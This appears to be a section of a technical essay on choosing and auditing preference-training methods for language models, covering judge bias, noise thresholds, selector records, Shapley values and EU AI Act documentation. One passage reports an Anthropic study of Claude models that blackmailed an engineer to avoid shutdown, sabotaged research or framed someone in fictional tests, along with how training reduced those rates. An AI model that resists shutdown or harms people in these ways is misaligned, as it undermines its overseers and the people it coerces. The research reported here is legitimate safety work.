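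The severity of the problem varies. Across most of the datasets in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world changes in data, scores had an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on new domains and 2.0 on familiar ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on changed data too, with some clear exceptions. But both papers measured the same skill before and after the change, so they give less reason to expect that a language model's chat score will predict its refusals or the variety of its answers.

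### Choosing a method by a judge's win rate

When a developer uses the same AI judge to label the preference data and choose the training method, they optimize for that judge twice. Training teaches the model what the judge prefers, including its mistakes. The choice of method then favours whichever one produced the model that best exploits those mistakes.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a judge's score is a method's true quality plus an error due to style. Across methods, quality has standard deviation q and the error has standard deviation b, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Compared with picking a method at random, picking the one with the highest score raises the expected quality and the expected error by

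quality: c · q² / √(q² + b²)  error: c · b² / √(q² + b²)

For five methods, c is 1.16, as in the earlier calculation of lucky winners. With q = 1 point and b = 2, the winner scores 2.6 points above average, but only 0.5 points of that comes from better quality. Well-tuned methods often differ little in quality, so q is small and the judge's errors have more influence on which method wins.

Karouzos and colleagues' experiments with cooking questions show that changing the judge can change which training method looks better. Models trained on an engineering forum often answered in an engineer's style. The standard judge accepted this, but a second judge had instructions to penalize answers in the wrong style. Across four mixes of training data, the standard judge preferred SFT to DPO three times, while the second judge preferred DPO every time. All the differences were below two points, so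 some of the reversals may be due to chance, but a method selector would be selecting for gains of about that size.

The judge's scores also didn't reflect a loss of variety. When models were trained on a larger model's summaries, about 10% of their own summaries followed one template, starting with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human summaries and those of models trained on the original data. The repetitive models still had the highest win rates, because each summary read well by itself.

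Using different judges for labelling, selection and the final test reduces this problem, provided the judges do not share biases. Counting templates or refusals directly avoids relying on a judge's general impression.

### A threshold at 20% label noise

A selector can also make behaviour less predictable through random error in its measurements. Suppose a developer uses DPO when label noise is below 20% and a noise-robust loss when it is above. The true rate is 19%, so the rule should choose DPO. To estimate the rate, the developer has flawless labelers judge 170 random pairs again. The standard error is

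√(0.19 × 0.81 / 170) ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points. The threshold is only a third of a standard error above the true rate, so the estimate exceeds 20% about 37% of the time and the developer picks the other method. Two teams measuring the same dataset independently would choose different methods 47% of the time (2 × 0.37 × 0.63).

The chance of a wrong choice falls slowly as more pairs are relabelled, and cutting it to 5% would take about 4,200 relabelled pairs. If the true rate were exactly 20%, either choice would remain equally likely, however many pairs were relabelled.

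Choosing the wrong method near the threshold should barely change the score the designer used to set that threshold, because the two methods score about equally there. But the designer may never have compared how the methods affect refusals or forgetting. In Karouzos and colleagues' OLMo experiment, switching between DPO and KTO would have changed the safety score by more than 30 points. A small measurement error could therefore lead to a very different model with almost the same benchmark score.

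### Making the choice more stable

The developer can require a margin before switching. If the rule uses the noise-robust loss only when the estimate exceeds 25%, a dataset with a true noise rate of 19% triggers the switch about 2% of the time instead of 37%. The choice of method then becomes unstable for datasets with a true rate near 25%, so a margin helps most when few datasets fall there. For a dataset that changes over time, the developer can also wait to switch back until the estimate drops below 15%. This prevents frequent changes, but the method then depends on the dataset's history as well as its current noise.

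Another option is to have a default method and require a written reason for each exception. A reason based on the data format, such as unpaired ratings, should count for more than one such as "the measured noise was 21%", which depends on a noisy estimate. The noise measurement should count for even less without evidence that the alternative method works better at that noise level.

Every method the rule can choose, even rarely, needs the same behavioural tests. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which examine specific behaviours that an ordinary held-out test may miss. For a language model, these could measure refusals for each kind of harm, performance on subjects missing from the training data, and whether irrelevant details in the prompt change the answer. Developers can also track the probability of preferred responses and how much answers vary when a prompt is repeated,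 neither of which needs a judge.

These tests require training more models as the portfolio grows. With two base models and five seeds for each, testing one method requires ten trained models and testing three requires 30.

### What experience with one method is worth

Using one general method for every dataset gives a developer more experience with that method. Suppose a developer has trained 20 models with one method and has never seen a particular failure. If the models count as independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%. If the developer had instead trained five models with each of four methods, again without seeing the failure, the limit for each method would be about 45%. The difference is smaller when methods share failures, as DPO and IPO share displacement, because experience with one method is then partly evidence about the other.

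A familiar method can still fail badly when the data violate its assumptions. DPO severely reduced refusals in both of the models Razin and colleagues tested, and using it again would not have made it safer. But a repeatable failure is easier to investigate than one that appears only when a selector chooses an unusual method. Razin and colleagues found the preference pairs responsible, kept using DPO, and fixed the problem by changing the data.

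Consistency is therefore valuable mainly to developers who test for failures and record them. A developer who uses DPO for everything and looks only at win rates could cause the same damage in every model.

### Training data and how far good behaviour carries over

Even with a fixed method, the content of the training data can determine whether good behaviour extends to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked at how to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main comparison used SFT throughout and varied the examples. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

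| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with better ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |

Training on about 30 million tokens of good behaviour in near-copies of the test had only a small effect. Adding explanations of why the behaviour was right helped much more. To produce the explanations, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions about values, then removed those instructions before training.

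A smaller dataset on a different kind of task, in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked better still. The AI itself is not tempted to do anything in these examples. Training on three million tokens of this advice brought misbehaviour to roughly 1%, the same result as training on about 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader set of automated audits. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

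The results also give a real example of underspecification. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and Claude Opus 4.5 both had blackmail rates near zero. But Sonnet misbehaved much more often than Opus in situations far from those dilemmas, so the blackmail test alone could not have distinguished the two models.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers report that using their prompt datasets for reinforcement learning instead of SFT had similar effects, but they give no figures. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's models and tests, and most of it from its smaller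 models, so other developers may get different results.

Developers can also get different behaviour by changing an earlier stage of training, even if they keep the preference method and its data the same. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models were trained on documents about their intended values after pretraining and before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values depending on which documents were used.

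## What an auditor needs when the method depends on the data

Someone who knew only the loss and the alignment data of those two models could not have explained why their values differed. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, a customer or an independent researcher, can face the same difficulty with any released model. Training is auditable here if an outsider can establish how the developer trained the model, why they trained it that way, and whether the stated reason holds.

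An auditor depends heavily on the developer's records because a trained model, unlike a SAT solver's answer, comes with no certificate that an outsider can check.

### An invented record

A developer who chooses the training method based on the data needs to record the candidate methods, the measurements, the version of the selector, the rejected options and the evidence for the rule, as well as the data, the method and the settings. Suppose a company has trained a customer-service assistant, and its rule picked rDPO, the noise-corrected version of DPO.

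| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Data | 48,000 preference pairs, version 3, copy stored |
| Starting model | SFT model with 8 billion parameters, version 12 |
| Method and settings | rDPO, β = 0.1, one epoch; ε = 0.14, assuming old and new labelers err equally often |
| Portfolio | DPO, KTO, rDPO |
| Measurement | New labelers disagreed with 24% of 400 random labels |
| Selector | Version 2, dated 3 March: KTO for unpaired data, rDPO if disagreement exceeds 20%, otherwise DPO |
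| Rejected options | DPO (predicted win rate 1.2 points lower); KTO (data are paired) |
| Evidence | 126 training runs on 14 datasets from six families; selector beat DPO on four of six held-out families |

A company that always used DPO would need only the first three rows for each model, plus one explanation of why it uses DPO.

### Checking the record

Replaying the rule takes seconds. The auditor gives version 2 of the selector the recorded measurement and confirms that it returns rDPO.

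Checking the measurement takes longer. If the auditor has people judge a fresh sample of 400 pairs, any disagreement rate from about 18% to 30% would be consistent with the reported 24%. Having them judge the original 400 pairs instead removes the sampling error and leaves only differences in judgement. The auditor can also question the assumption behind ε, because if the new labelers made no mistakes, the right value would be 0.24 and the company's correction removed only part of the noise.

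The main weakness is in the evidence row. A selector with an even chance of beating DPO on each family would win on at least four of six families 34% of the time. The record is complete, but its justification for using rDPO is weak.

The auditor could test that reason directly by training a DPO model on the same data. Confirming a lead of 1.2 points at two standard errors would take about 14,000 test prompts per model if the two results were independent, and more if random seeds matter. Repeating all 126 runs would cost far more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that it spent $2 million on post-training and related experiments for one 8-billion-parameter model.

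An auditor with access to the weights can partly check whether the company used the method it named. IPO at β = 0.1 pulls each pair's margin h towards 5, while DPO has no such target. Margins that cluster near 5 would suggest IPO, although a short run or a later training stage could hide the pattern.

The date in the selector row helps show that the developer did not write the rule afterwards to justify its choice. A developer could also get the result it prefers by measuring repeatedly. In the earlier example of an unstable choice, a dataset with 19% noise crossed a 20% threshold in 37% of samples. A developer that drew three samples and reported only the highest would report a value above the threshold 75% of the time. To rule this out, the developer can file the rule and the sampling plan with a third party before measuring anything, then report every measurement.

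### Two comparisons

A rule that chooses the training method based on the dataset gives an auditor more to examine than a single fixed method does. A rule with three yes-or-no conditions can have eight branches, and a released model comes from only one of them. An auditor who wants to approve the rule for future models has to test the other branches too.

Matching the method to the data also makes successive models harder to compare. Suppose the company trained last year's assistant with DPO on old data and this year's with rDPO on new data, and the new one refuses fewer dangerous requests. The data or the method could be responsible. To separate their effects, the auditor needs two more models, one trained with rDPO on the old data and one with DPO on the new data. If the company had used DPO both times and changed only the data, the auditor could attribute the difference to the data, apart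 from chance variation between runs.

However, a written rule can be easier to audit than informal judgement. Amazon's team explained why it preferred RL to DPO, and Hugging Face explained that APO-zero had the best test scores. Both explanations are useful, but an outsider cannot use them to determine which method either team would have chosen for another dataset. Anyone who applies a written rule to the same dataset gets the same result, and an auditor can also test whether irrelevant changes to the data alter that result.

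Choosing a method to fit the dataset can therefore help or hinder an auditor, depending on what it replaces. Most of the benefit comes from writing down the reason for the choice, and a developer who uses one method for every dataset can also do that, in a shorter record.

### Auditing a learned objective

DPO is derived from explicit assumptions, such as the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, so an auditor can check whether the data satisfy them. A loss found by automated search has no such derivation. Its record should describe the space of possible losses, the score that guided the search, the tasks that produced the score and the number of candidates. It should also include the exact code, because a printed formula can omit an important condition, as one did in Alfano and colleagues' paper.

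An auditor can still plot the slope of a learned loss. At the start of training, the slope with respect to z is −0.5 for DPO and about +0.78 for DiscoPOP. The positive slope means that DiscoPOP initially pushes the model towards the rejected response, which an auditor could have seen before anyone trained a model with it.

The plot has to cover the values that occur in real training, because Alfano and colleagues' evolved networks behaved irregularly outside a narrow range of log-probabilities. The plot also shows only how the loss pushes on the two responses in a pair, so plotting DPO's slope would not have revealed the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues found. An auditor therefore also needs to test the trained model, whether the loss was learned or derived.

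### Measuring what each method contributes

Each method in a portfolio adds to the testing, so an auditor may want to know whether it contributes enough to justify keeping it. How well a method does alone and how much worse the portfolio does without it are the obvious measures, but both can mislead when methods are similar. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from the 2014 SAT Competition. Two versions of a solver called Riss each solved 172 of 300 problems in one track, but removing either one did not reduce the full portfolio's performance.

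They recommend the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine that the methods join the portfolio one at a time. Each receives credit for the improvement when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(earlier members and i) − v(earlier members) ]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n methods, and v is the performance of a perfect selector that can use only the listed methods. The Shapley values add up to the performance of the full portfolio.

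Spangher and colleagues' results for four methods on summaries and dialogue can serve as an example. Here, v is the average win rate under the 7B judge minus 50%, the level at which a model only matches its SFT version.

| Method | Alone | Loss if removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| REINFORCE | 19.0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| DPO | 19.0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| IPO | 10.0 | 0 | 2.5 |

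DPO and REINFORCE have identical scores, so removing either one doesn't lower the portfolio's score, while removing both lowers it by half a point. Their Shapley values are equal. But IPO has a Shapley value of 2.5 points, even though adding it to a portfolio that already contains any other method doesn't improve the score. All of that value comes from the orders in which IPO is added first. A positive Shapley value is therefore not enough reason to keep a method.

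The measures can disagree sharply for real solvers. In one track of the 2013 SAT Competition, the solver minipure ranked third from last by its standalone score but second by Shapley value. *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016) covers a problem that combines planning a route with packing a knapsack. One algorithm in that study had the lowest standalone score and the lowest Shapley value but the largest marginal contribution to the full portfolio. An auditor should therefore see all three measures.

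An old solver also loses much of its credit once an improved version appears. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a temporal Shapley value that accounts for when each solver appeared. This adjustment would matter for a portfolio of DPO variants, because many of them are small changes to DPO.

These calculations need no training beyond the runs that produced the table of scores. However, they assume perfect selection, and Fréchette and colleagues warn that a real selector may be unable to benefit from a method with a positive Shapley value.

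An auditor could apply the same formula to the selector's measurements, letting v be the gap closed by a selector that uses only a subset of them. With five measurements, this means fitting 32 small selectors to existing results, one for each subset. If most of the credit went to the reward margin, the auditor would know to check whether the selector was relying on a quirk of the reward model.

### Selectors that people can read

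The survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* cites several designers who chose a selector that was easy to understand, even though it performed slightly worse than the best one.

Some selection rules are much easier to read than others. A decision tree that is three yes-or-no questions deep has at most eight outcomes, and an auditor can read them all in a minute. In SATzilla, each solver's formula can draw on more than a thousand candidate terms, made up of features and their products. An auditor could inspect every weight in such a formula and still struggle to explain why one solver was chosen.

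Using readable rules in preference training may lose little, since the potential gains from selection appear small. But a readable rule can still be unreliable. For example, a threshold on the average reward margin is clear, but the result depends on which reward model is used.

### What European law requires

*Annex XI* of the European Union's AI Act sets out the technical documentation that companies must keep for general-purpose models. They must describe their training methods and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", as well as what the model is designed to optimise for. They must also describe how they obtained, selected and cleaned the data and, for models that pose systemic risks, adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable. The required detail depends on the model's size and risk.

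If the preference method is a key design choice, it seems that a provider that uses a selector must explain the selector's rule. *Annex XI* does not specifically require a list of rejected methods, the measurements that led to the choice, or the experiments behind the rule.

Providers can meet the documentation duty by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its *Model Documentation Form* recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on how and why the provider made its main design choices. The invented record above would fit within 200 words.

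The form's sample answer is much less detailed than that record. It gives the optimizer and the loss for pretraining, but describes preference training only as ten epochs on a dataset of human preferences. A provider could give this answer whether it used DPO, KTO or RLHF, so an auditor could not tell even which method it used.

Access is also limited. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can obtain the training description and the rationale only through a request that states its legal basis and purpose. Companies that build products on the model receive the description of data cleaning but not the training description or the rationale. The public gets a separate summary of the training content, for which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum standard.

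Providers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrections and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead.

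The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers whose models pose systemic risks received additional questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler (2026), whose firm represents GPAI providers, interprets the requests as a sign that the Office expects providers to have their documentation ready.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission's evaluators obtain source code, weights and the same access as the provider's own employees, as well as documents. They can also require the provider to turn off logging that would track their work. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

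Such access could let an evaluator replay a selector and examine the trained model's margins. Checking a selection rule would require the preference data and records of earlier training runs. The regulation's list of possible forms of access mentions neither, although the list is open-ended and the Commission can request documents separately.

A lack of staff may limit the EU AI Office more than a lack of legal power. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which considers the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

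### What developers publish

Outside auditors without these powers have to rely on what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of this drop may come from changes in the scoring, because 55 indicators were new and several others had become stricter. The set of companies also changed.

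The results on training methods are more directly relevant. About half the companies disclosed their training stages and each stage's objective, fewer than in earlier editions. Wan and colleagues had left these indicators largely unchanged, so stricter scoring is less likely to explain the decline. Only IBM released code that lets outsiders train the model.

Companies disclosed even less about their data. On average, they satisfied 15% of the indicators for properties such as size, languages and subject areas, and eight of the 13 satisfied none. An outsider could not repeat a selector's measurements on data a company keeps private.

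The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies that disclose little do so largely by choice.

A high score would not make a company's choice of training method auditable, because none of the 100 indicators covers the reasons for that choice. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge the evidence for the choice, because no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. They could not rule out that a method did better in a comparison partly because the test questions were in the model's training data.
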